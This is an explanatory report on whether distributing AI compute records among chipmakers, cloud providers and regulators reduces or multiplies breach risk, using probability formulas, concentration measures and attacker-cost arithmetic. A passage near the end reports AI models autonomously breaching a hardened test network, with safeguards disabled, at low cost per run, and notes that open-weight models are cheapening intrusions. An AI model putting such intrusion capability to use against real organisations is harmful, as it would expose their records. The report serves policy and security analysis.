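# Does Spreading Compute Records Across Many Holders Reduce or Multiply Breach Risk?

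## What compute records are and who holds them

Compute records show who bought, holds, rents or uses AI chips, where the chips are and how much computing they do. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for this computing power and the infrastructure around it. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic behind AI, which is mostly multiplication and addition on an enormous scale. Developers of the most capable systems need tens of thousands of these chips working together, and many rent them from cloud companies because such clusters cost so much to build.

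Governments want compute records because chips are physical objects, which officials can find, count and withhold much more easily than software or ideas. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites these properties, and the small number of companies in the supply chain, as the reason to regulate AI through its hardware. An export-control officer might want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still in Malaysia, and who is using it. An official worried about dangerous AI models might want to know who has enough chips to train one.

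A holder is any organization, public or private, that stores compute records. A foreign intelligence service or rival company that stole these records could work out who is preparing a large training run, where the hardware is, and which customers a cloud company serves. A smuggler could find out which sales investigators can see. Where the records are stored therefore matters for security. If they are all in a single government database, an intruder could steal them all in one breach. If dozens of companies keep them instead, an intruder has more places to try, and some of those companies may protect their files poorly.

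### The life of a compute record

Each step in an accelerator's path from the factory to the customer who rents it creates a record, and each firm involved has its own commercial reason to keep one. The chipmaker gives the accelerator a serial number and sells it, often to a company that builds it into a server. That company or a later reseller sells the server to a data center operator, which installs it in a particular rack and building. A cloud provider, which may also be the operator, then rents out the accelerator by the hour.

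| Step | Record | Usual holder | Business reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and model | Chipmaker | Warranty and returns |
| First sale | Buyer, quantity, price, delivery address | Chipmaker and buyer | Accounts, tax, export paperwork |
| Resale | Next buyer, server details | Reseller and buyer | Accounts, support contracts |
| Installation | Building, rack, network address | Data center operator | Maintenance, insurance |
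| Rental | Customer's identity, contract, payment details | Cloud provider | Billing, credit checks |
| Use | Number of chips, hours, load on the hardware | Cloud provider | Invoices, capacity planning |

The first half of this chain is easier to lose track of. A chipmaker's sales file lists the company that bought the chip from it, which may be several sales away from the final user. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faced an indictment in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In such a scheme, the chipmaker's record of the sale can be accurate without helping to establish where the chip ended up.

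Cloud providers know much more about the last two steps. Heim and colleagues describe them as record keepers because they store customer and technical data to send bills, manage their machines and check that they have delivered the promised service. They keep these records for as long as regulations or business needs require.

A billing record can be surprisingly informative. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers already charge by the chip-hour, and that anyone can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. The invoice shows 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the customer keeps it 40 percent busy, the total comes to:

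7,200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 operations

That is the scale of a serious training run, and estimating it takes only an invoice, a public specification sheet and a guess about how busy the chips were.

Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from data they already have whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one, but providers would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on. Someone who steals compute records therefore learns who is doing what, where, and on what scale, but does not get the model itself.

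No single company normally holds all of this information. The chipmaker has records of serial numbers and first buyers, the data center operator has locations, and the cloud provider has customers and usage. The exception is a large technology company that runs its own data centers for its own AI work. It holds everything from the purchase order to the usage log, and it may have no outside customers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to such companies, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by labeling its computing as internal.

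### Keeping records and reporting them

A government can place two separate duties on these companies: keeping records and reporting them to an authority. People often confuse the two, which Heim and colleagues distinguished in 2024. The distinction matters a good deal for security because only reporting gives a record a new holder.

In their account, providers would in many cases keep the information they collect and hand it over only when an existing legal power applied, for example under a warrant or after a sanctions violation. They reserve proactive reporting for particular events, such as a very large training run. They also describe an intermediate option, in which regulators could see high-level figures on request while the detailed files stayed confidential with the provider unless an enforcement case or a lawsuit required them. Aggregated and anonymized statistics would be enough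 for some policy purposes, such as tracking how unevenly a country's computing power is distributed.

Heim and colleagues give three uses for compute records: showing how AI development is moving, tying customers to real legal entities, and identifying who was responsible for an accident or a crime. The billing data that companies already keep serves the first use fairly well. It serves the other two only if the customer's name is genuine and the provider has not yet deleted the file, and neither is certain without a legal requirement. A legal duty to keep records mostly makes existing files more complete and longer-lived, which also makes them more valuable to thieves.

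### Early proposals

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 came in two forms, one built around the chip and the other around the customer.

A chip register would list each advanced chip and its owner. Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed an international version in a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance. Producers, sellers and resellers would report chip transfers to a common database. This is the clearest example of a central register among the early ideas, because its value depends on the database tracking every chip through every sale.

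Customer identification for cloud computing was modeled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their clients are. When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI computing. They proposed that providers above a set threshold of computing should gather customer information, run fraud detection, keep records, and report to the government any customer that matched an official high-risk profile. They argued in part that a government cannot take back a chip once it has gone abroad, whereas a provider can cut off a rental at any time and always knows how much computing the customer is using. Under this scheme, most of the records would have stayed with the providers, and the government would have received a small portion.

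The Biden administration took up part of the idea in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers with very large workloads. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the scheme's central idea has since returned through export controls.

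### What US law requires now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data center could therefore rent computing capacity to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

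In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips sold to China with case-by-case review. Under one condition in the Federal Register text, the company receiving the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The rule thus leads foreign companies to build up files on their customers and hold them on their own systems.

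A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if they are going to a data center that will supply a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

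Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bits gives about the same TPP whichever figure the manufacturer advertises. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of around 36,000 each. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a leading developer's cluster.

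Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's total also combines "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single whole. The firm advises operators to consider serving the affected customers from separate facilities. Either way, an operator must know which customers fall into the group and how much capacity it offers them across all its sites. That probably means one company bringing together figures that used to be kept in different places.

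An exporter must get a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will serve this purpose. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate failure to look. A company therefore gets little protection from not questioning its customers, and if it does question them, it has good reason to keep the answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out robust checks on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the countries concerned. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) concludes that a data center's customer relationships and ownership information may now matter as much to compliance as the destination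 of the hardware.

A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the data center begins supplying significant computing to the affected companies after the sale. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain one.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports.

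Firms keep customer and ownership files, records of the questions they asked and the answers they received, and a running account of how much computing the affected customers can access. General export regulations already require exporters to keep transaction records for five years. Firms send BIS license applications, and exporters also send it reports on exempt shipments to the five countries. BIS will therefore accumulate a sizable collection of filings worth protecting. That collection is still far from a register of chips or their users, and none of the changes BIS lists in its summary of the rule creates one. A US cloud provider renting chips in Texas to a US customer will keep producing the same bills and logs, with no new filing under this rule.

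Congress may add to the list with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. The first requirements would be due within 180 days of enactment, according to Legis1. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion of chips to restricted buyers, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed it among three chip measures due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill.

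The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 5, 2026, though its chances looked good. Two days earlier Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a slate of chip bills for the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) counted three bills and described Scott's approval as the last one needed. Given the list from July, the Chip Security Act is very likely among them, but congressional leaders had yet to release the text. If passed, the act would create records of checks on where chips are after their sale, which ordinary commerce does not reliably produce, and it would then matter a great deal who stores them.

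### Three layouts

There are three basic ways to arrange compute records among holders.

A *central register* is one database, usually a government's, that gathers records from many sources. *Partitioned records* are divided so that each holder has a different part. *Duplicated records* are kept in full by more than one holder.

Compute records are now mostly partitioned, both by customer and by type. Each cloud provider has files on its own clients but not on a competitor's, and different companies in the supply chain hold different types of record, with serial numbers at one and usage logs at another. Some information is still held more than once. A sale appears in both the seller's and the buyer's books, and a developer that rents from three clouds appears in the records of all three. But these overlaps are small compared with the duplication that a deliberate second copy of everything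 would create.

A central register normally adds a copy of the records without replacing the private files, though the debate often treats one store and many stores as alternatives. A cloud provider that sent its customer list to a government would still need its own copy to send invoices. A reseller needs its sales records for the tax authorities, a chipmaker needs serial numbers to honor warranties, and exporters must keep their records for five years.

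Suppose ten cloud providers have 100 large customers each. With no register, there are ten places to break into, and a thief who breaks into one gets 100 customers' records. If a government builds a register that copies all of these records, the providers still hold their own, and the register becomes an eleventh place to break into, with the records of all 1,000 customers. Each record is then in two places, and a thief can get it by breaking into either one.

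How much the copy matters depends on what it contains. The high-risk reports that Egan and Heim proposed would duplicate a few customers' records, while a full chip register would duplicate ownership data for the whole market but not usage logs. A government can also leave the records with the companies and ask them questions as needed, which keeps the second copy small or avoids it.

A register could be the only store for records that exist purely because a government wants them, such as the results of location checks under the Chip Security Act, or ownership research that a company would never have done for its own purposes. A company could in principle send these records to the register and delete its own copies, if the law allowed it. But the November rule gives companies a reason to keep the evidence, since they may later have to show what they knew about a customer.

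## Three measures of breach risk and why they disagree

"Breach risk" can mean at least three things, and spreading compute records across many holders moves them in different directions. The *chance of at least one breach* is the probability that someone steals records from any holder in a given year. The *expected share of records exposed* is the fraction of records that thieves would take in an average year. The *chance of whole-set loss* is the probability that thieves get all or nearly all of the records. A minister who has to explain every leak to parliament will care about the first measure, while a counterintelligence officer may care only about the last.

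### The formulas

Suppose n holders each keep an equal and separate part of the records, and each has the same chance p of a breach in a given year. A breach exposes all of that holder's records. Suppose also that breaches are independent, so a breach at one holder doesn't change the chance of a breach at another. Holders that rely on the same supplier violate this assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

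One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All n of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n, and in every other case there is at least one breach:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Each holder has 1/n of the records and loses them with probability p, so each adds p/n to the expected share:

expected share exposed = n × (p/n) = p

The number of holders cancels out. Dividing the records among more companies makes each theft smaller and thefts more frequent, by the same factor.

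For thieves to get the whole set, every holder must suffer a breach:

chance of whole-set loss = p^n

With a single holder, all three formulas give p, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. As n grows, the first approaches 1, the second stays at p, and the third approaches 0.

Engineers use the same arithmetic for machines. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a "series" model, in which the system fails as soon as one component fails, and a "parallel" model, in which the system can survive one or more failures. Counting every leak as a failure treats the holders as components in series, while counting only the loss of the whole set treats them as components in parallel.

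*Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017) examines a similar conflict by modeling a file split into blocks across several rented machines. A thief needs every block to read the file, but a vandal can ruin it by damaging any one of them, so adding blocks makes the file harder to steal and easier to destroy. The paper sets a limit on the chance of destruction, then finds the number of blocks that makes theft least likely within that limit. The limit can't be derived mathematically because it depends on how much the owner minds each outcome.

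### A worked example

The table below assumes that each holder has a 2% chance of being breached each year. That figure is illustrative, not an estimate for any real company.

| Layout | At least one breach | Expected share exposed | Whole-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One register, no other files | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fifty equal partitioned holders | 63.6% | 2% | Practically zero |
| Three full copies | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
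| Fifty equal partitioned holders plus a register | 64.3% | 3.96% | 2% |

Fifty partitioned holders, each with a 2% annual chance of a breach, would average one breach a year. The chance of at least one is lower than 100% because some years would have more than one. About 36% of years would have no breaches, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. A typical breach exposes a fiftieth of the records. Losing the whole set would require every one of the fifty holders to be breached, which has a probability of about 10^−85 (0.02^50) in a given year.

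Records are also spread across "many holders" when three holders each keep a full copy, but then a thief needs only one copy. Any breach therefore exposes everything, and all three measures equal 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Duplication helps with problems such as recovering from a fire, but it gives no protection against theft.

In the last row, the companies keep their own files alongside the register, as they normally would. A record stays secret only if both copies are safe, so it has a 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, chance of exposure. Adding the register to the fifty private files nearly doubles the expected share of records exposed and raises the chance of whole-set loss from practically zero to 2%. The register's advantage, 2% against 63.6%, holds only if it replaces the private files.

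The 2% figure is lower than the rates in the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), an analysis of publicly reported security incidents by a cyber-risk research firm. The study estimates that a typical organization's yearly chance of at least one significant incident was 9.3% in 2024, up from 2.5% in 2008. For the information sector, the estimate is 8.4%. These rates are probably too high for the theft of compute records, because they include ransomware and system failures and cover only organizations in the institute's incident database, which leaves out firms with no recorded incidents. An intruder may also get in without reaching the compute records.

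If each holder had an 8.4% chance of being breached, the fifty partitioned holders would have a 98.8% chance of at least one breach and an expected share of records exposed of 8.4%, while losing the whole set would still be practically impossible. A single register would score 8.4% on all three measures. The higher breach rate increases the risks but doesn't change how the layouts rank on each measure.

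The assumption that every holder has the same p is harder to defend. A large register may attract more determined thieves than a small company's customer list, and the Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) found that cybersecurity preparedness dips among mid-size firms. The formulas can account for these differences if each holder has its own p. The expected share, for example, becomes the sum of each holder's share multiplied by its breach chance.

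### Large and small holders

The assumption of fifty equal holders also fits the AI chip market poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has around 25%, and all Chinese companies together have just over 5%. Epoch AI also estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

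Suppose three of the fifty holders have 25% of the records each and the other 47 split the remaining quarter, about 0.5% each. If p is still 2% for every holder, the chance of at least one breach is still 63.6% and the expected share is still 2%. But this layout is more dangerous than fifty equal parts, because a single breach at one of the three large holders exposes a quarter of all the records. The chance of at least one such breach is 5.9% a year. With fifty equal holders, a loss that large would take thirteen breaches in the same year, which has a probability of about one in 70 billion.

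A standard way to measure concentration is to square each participant's share and add up the squares. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on credit risk concentration* (2006), which examines how banks measure the danger of lending too much to a few borrowers, calls this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It runs from 0, for countless tiny participants, to 1, for a monopoly. For the fifty unequal holders it comes to:

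3 × 0.25² + 47 × 0.0053² ≈ 0.189

If n holders are equal, the sum of squares is 1/n. Turning the sum upside down therefore gives an *effective number of holders*:

1 / 0.189 ≈ 5.3

The squares come from the variance, which measures how widely the yearly loss varies around its average. If breaches are independent, the variance of the share exposed is p(1 − p) times the sum of squared shares. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 14 percentage points for one register, 2 points for fifty equal holders and 6.1 points for the fifty unequal holders. By this measure, fifty holders of very different sizes carry about the same risk as five equal ones.

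A simulation in the Basel Committee's paper shows how much one large item matters. In each portfolio, one loan was ten times the size of the others, which were all equal, and every loan had a 1% chance of default. With ten loans, the loss at the 99.9% level, which the bank would exceed at most once in a thousand cases, was 52.6% of the portfolio, exactly the large loan's share. With 3,000 loans, it was 9.5%, still well above the average loss of 1%, partly because the simulated borrowers tended to default together.

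The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision considers the index a natural measure when loans differ only in size, but unreliable when their chances of default also differ. The same caution applies to compute records. If the three big holders protect their files much better than the 47 small ones, an effective number of 5.3 makes the layout look worse than it is.

Putting 5.3 into the formula for whole-set loss would also be a mistake. The result is a chance of about one in a billion, but a thief who is satisfied with 75% of the records needs to breach only the three big holders. The chance that all three suffer a breach in the same year is 0.02³, or one in 125,000.

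Thieves can also collect the records over several years. Over ten years, each holder has an 18.3% chance of at least one breach, and the chance that all three big holders are breached is 0.6%. If the stolen files all reach the same buyer and the old ones are still useful, that buyer has three quarters of the set. With fifty equal holders, the chance of losing everything over a decade is still negligible. Partitioning therefore protects much less when a few companies hold most of the records than when the same number of companies hold equal shares.

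Epoch's figures give a rough estimate for the real market. Google's 25% share contributes 0.0625 to the sum of squares. The other four large owners hold about 46% between them, which adds at least 0.053, the value for an equal split. Even if all other holdings were negligible, the effective number of owners would be at most about 8.7. Chip ownership is only a proxy for shares of the records, since owners rent chips to one another and Meta has no cloud business. Records of first sales are probably even more concentrated, because so few companies make the chips.

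### The harm curve

Which of the three measures to use depends on how much harm a partial theft does. The *harm curve* describes how harm grows with the share of records stolen. Harm may grow in proportion to that share, come mostly from the first few records, or occur only when thieves have a nearly complete set.

If a rival cloud company steals contract prices, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of records stolen, because each one lets the rival undercut one more contract. The right measure is then the expected share of records stolen. By that measure, one register and fifty partitioned holders tie at 2%, and any layout with extra copies does worse.

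Data on what breaches cost companies do not fit this curve well, although it is a tempting default because it allows a fixed price per record. The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested a widely quoted average cost per record on the kind of incidents it was meant for, and found that the resulting estimate had about a 74% chance of being off by 100% or more. *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, reports that a fixed price explained 13% of the variation in costs in one year's data and 2% in the next. Such a price understates the cost of small breaches and greatly overstates that of large ones, so a company's costs seem to rise less than proportionally with the number of records lost. These data cover only the costs of the company that lost the records, and the harm to other companies or to a country's security could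 follow a different curve.

Harm can also come mostly from the first few records leaked. If customers of cloud providers disclose their owners and their plans for the chips because they expect confidentiality, the first public leak at any provider might make customers across the industry much less candid, and a second leak would add little harm. If a government gives every provider the same list of suspected front companies to check customers against, smugglers who steal it from any one provider learn which of their companies to abandon. In both cases, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one breach, and a single register at 2% is far safer than fifty holders at 63.6%.

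Medical records have a similar problem. *DEUS* (2023), a design for sharing patient files among hospitals and doctors, favors distributed storage because a breach affects only a fraction of the patients. It also warns that even the smallest breach is very serious because of what the files contain.

The risk is different when an adversary wants one particular record, although the harm again comes from very little data. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know where a certain military contractor rents its chips, and only one provider has the answer. Breaching any of the other 49 would not help. The chance of exposure is 2% whether the record is held in a register or by that provider, and 3.96% if it is held in both places.

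A smuggling network looking for chips that nobody is tracking needs almost all the providers' files, because a serial number missing from one file may be in another. A rival government that wants a precise count of another country's AI chips also needs nearly complete records. It already has public estimates such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which relies on company disclosures and analysts' figures and attributes a significant minority of computing power to unnamed "Other" owners. One small provider's records would hardly improve on those estimates, but a full register would replace them with a count. For both adversaries, the relevant measure is the chance of whole-set loss, and partitioned records are much the safest by that measure.

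US secrecy law recognizes this kind of harm. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not and that itself qualifies for classification. Compute records could easily have this property. A thief who wants to match customers to buildings may need both a cloud provider's customer file and a data center operator's location file. If each file has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. If a register already joins the two files and has the same 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of exposing the matches through that register is 2%.

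Cryptographers can design storage so that harm begins only after a thief has breached several holders. *Quantifying the Cost of Privately Storing Data in Distributed Storage Systems* (2022) describes secret sharing, which turns a file into pieces stored on several servers. A chosen number of pieces can rebuild the file, but a thief with even one piece fewer learns nothing.

Different records can thus call for different curves, and one US rule already treats data this way. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts sales and other transfers of Americans' data to countries such as China. It covers any amount of precise location data for listed government sites, and any amount of data marketed as being about government personnel. It covers other data only above certain thresholds, which include 100 people for genomic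 data, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for identifiers, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data*. The rule deals with transactions rather than thefts, but it shows that officials have judged how much of each kind of data an adversary would need.

The department also explains how small amounts of data can add up. If 50 sources each gave the same buyer genomic data on 99 people, each source would be below the threshold, but the buyer would have data on nearly 5,000 people. The department adds that a sample of 10% or less can be enough to draw conclusions about a whole population.

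Suppose thieves could learn most of what they wanted from any 10% of the compute records. With a single register, the probability of a breach in a given year is 2%. With fifty equal holders, thieves would need at least five breaches in a year, which has a probability of only 0.3%. With the three big holders and 47 small ones, a single large breach is enough, and the probability is 5.9%. The risk therefore depends on how much data a thief needs compared with how much each holder has. In practice 10% might not be enough, because one provider's customers are not a random sample of the market.

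A formula from finance can be used to compare whole curves. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) calculates the expected cost of bank failures by raising the number of failed banks to a power, multiplying by the probability of that outcome, and adding up the results for all outcomes. With a power of 1, cost grows in proportion to the number of failures. With a higher power, several banks failing together do more damage than the same number failing separately. The paper uses only powers of 1 and above, but a power below 1 can represent cases where the first failure does more harm than each later one.

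The next table applies the formula to the share of records exposed, again with an illustrative p of 2%. Each entry is the expected yearly harm as a percentage of the harm from losing every record. Losing a quarter of the records does half of that maximum harm with a power of 0.5, but only about 6% of it with a power of 2.

| Layout | Early harm (power 0.5) | Harm in step (power 1) | Late harm (power 2) |
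|---|---|---|---|
| One register, no other files | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Fifty equal holders | 11.0% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Three large and 47 small holders | 8.1% | 2% | 0.41% |
| Fifty equal holders plus a register | 12.8% | 3.96% | 2.1% |

Moving the records from one register to fifty equal holders multiplies the expected harm by about five and a half in the first column and divides it by about 25 in the last, although the companies, their files and their chances of a breach are the same in both. Spreading records can therefore reduce breach risk if the concern is a smuggler who needs the full list, and multiply it if the concern is customers who will stop talking after the first leak, so people who disagree about the same layout can both be right.

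## The argument against one large store

The worked examples gave every holder the same 2% chance of a breach in a year, whether it kept a fiftieth of the compute records or all of them. Critics of central registers would reject that assumption. They argue that a larger store draws more capable attackers, that one successful intrusion exposes everything, and that any extra defense the owner buys does not offset the extra attention from attackers. The argument depends on all three claims, because a register's size matters much less if its owner can keep the better attackers out or limit what they can take.

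The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in VentureBeat's *Centralized Vs. Decentralized Data Systems* that central systems create "high-value attack targets", such as a single database of 10 million credit card numbers, which attract well-resourced hackers. In his view, storing each user's data separately changes what hackers stand to gain. Schneier had a commercial interest in this argument as chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company whose business is that kind of storage, but simple arithmetic can show when he would be right.

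### What a thief earns

Suppose an intrusion costs $1 million and always succeeds, and the full set of compute records is worth $10 million to a thief. Breaking into a central register that holds the full set earns a net $9 million. Now suppose the records are split equally among fifty companies, with each share worth $200,000. Breaking into one company loses $800,000, and breaking into all fifty loses $40 million. A thief who wants money would therefore attack the register but not the companies.

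The register is also worth attacking even when the attempt will probably fail. If the data is worth $10 million to a thief, an attack that costs $1 million is profitable on average as long as it has more than a 10% chance of success. The same attack on a single company's share would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, because the share is worth less than the attack costs. In this example, partitioning removes the motive for an attack and makes each theft smaller, so each company's chance of a breach falls.

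This result depends on equal shares. If three companies each hold 25% of the records, each collection is worth $2.5 million and an attacker makes a profit of $1.5 million from it. Only the 47 small companies, with shares worth about $53,000 each, would be unprofitable to attack.

The argument also assumes that a share's value is proportional to its size, which the harm curve already put in doubt. If the first few records are the most valuable, and value grows with the square root of the share stolen, a fiftieth of the records is worth about $1.4 million and attacking any of the fifty companies is profitable. If value grows with the square of the share, a fiftieth is worth only $4,000. Partitioning therefore deters thieves best when they need a nearly complete set, and may not deter them at all when a small sample is enough.

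A foreign intelligence service may not care about profit. It might spend more than $1 million breaking into a single small provider to find out where one military contractor rents its chips.

### When intrusions get cheaper

The $1 million price applies only if the thief builds new tools for each company, but thieves can often reuse their tools. Suppose developing a tool costs $900,000 and each use costs another $100,000. The first share loses $800,000, but every further share brings in $100,000 more than it costs. The thief breaks even at the ninth company and is $4.1 million ahead after the fiftieth.

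The price could also fall much further at small companies than at a well-defended register. The last row of the table is based on assumed prices of $10,000 for each small company and $1 million for the register.

| Cost of an intrusion | Profit from the register | Profit from one share | Profit from all fifty shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million each time | $9 million | −$800,000 | −$40 million |
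| $900,000 for a tool, then $100,000 per use | $9 million | −$800,000 | $4.1 million |
| $10,000 per small company, $1 million for the register | $9 million | $190,000 | $9.5 million |

In the last row, robbing the fifty companies is more profitable than robbing the register. The switch comes at $20,000 per company, when fifty small intrusions cost as much as one large one. At that point, the register's larger haul no longer makes it the more attractive target.

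A thief who has to break into fifty companies could be caught at any of them. If each intrusion carries a 5% risk of discovery, and the company that discovers it warns the others in time, the thief has only a 7.7% chance (0.95^50) of collecting all the records. But competing companies may be slow to warn each other, and a thief who attacks them all at once leaves little time for warnings.

AI may already have made intrusions cheap enough for the scenario in the last row to be realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network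 without human help in all 12 attempts, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

If an attempt costs $168 and a share is worth $200,000, an attacker profits on average whenever the chance of success is better than about 1 in 1,190. Attacking all fifty companies once would cost $8,400.

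Those prices are for a test, and a real theft would cost more. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 covers only the use of the model, while a thief also has to work out which files matter, find a buyer and risk prison. The $10,000 in the table is a guess, set at about sixty times the test price to allow for such costs.

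Safeguards on the leading commercial models may not keep attacks expensive for long, because thieves can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts these models about four months behind the leaders on the institute's earlier tests. One test run of a fixed length cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are per attempt, so a cheaper model that fails more often may not cost less per success.

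The same change appears to be happening outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to reusable hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which matters for small companies that have put off basic maintenance because they seemed unlikely targets.

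Cheap intrusion threatens a register too. Zero Energy was a hardened network, yet breaking into it cost a few hundred dollars. Unless active defenders make a large difference, the $1 million price for breaking into a well-protected register may be as outdated as the price for breaking into a small company.

### The size of the largest thefts

Several studies have looked at how large data breaches get and which organizations suffer them. Nearly all their data concern personal information, such as names and card numbers, but this is the best available evidence on whether big collections lose more.

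A few very large thefts account for almost everything lost. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, combined two international databases and examined breaches from January 2007 to April 2015. Breaches of more than 50,000 records were less than 10% of the events but more than 99% of the records. The sizes of these large breaches roughly followed a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls quite slowly as the size rises. With their estimate for 2015, it is:

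chance that a large breach exceeds x records ≈ (50,000 / x)^0.37

For 10 million records, the formula gives 14%. The researchers also found an upper limit on breach size, about 200 million records at the time, and accounting for it lowers the figure to 10%. Without that limit, an exponent below 1 would make the average breach size infinite, so past averages would be a poor guide to future losses.

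Researchers disagree about whether breaches are getting worse. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analyzed 2,253 US breaches with known sizes and found no growth in size or frequency over ten years. They concluded that a stable but very uneven distribution of breach sizes would produce the giant breaches in the news. Their model gave a 53.6% chance of at least one US breach of 10 million records or more in the following year. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette also found the frequency of large breaches stable, but thought those breaches were growing in size.

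In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) returned to the question with later data. They separated outside hacking from other causes and found that hacking breaches in the US were growing in both frequency and severity. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier result, since nearly two thirds of the breaches that Edwards and colleagues counted came from negligence, such as losing a laptop or publishing a file by mistake. A more valuable store doesn't make an employee more likely to lose a laptop, so the argument about attackers' incentives applies only to the rest.

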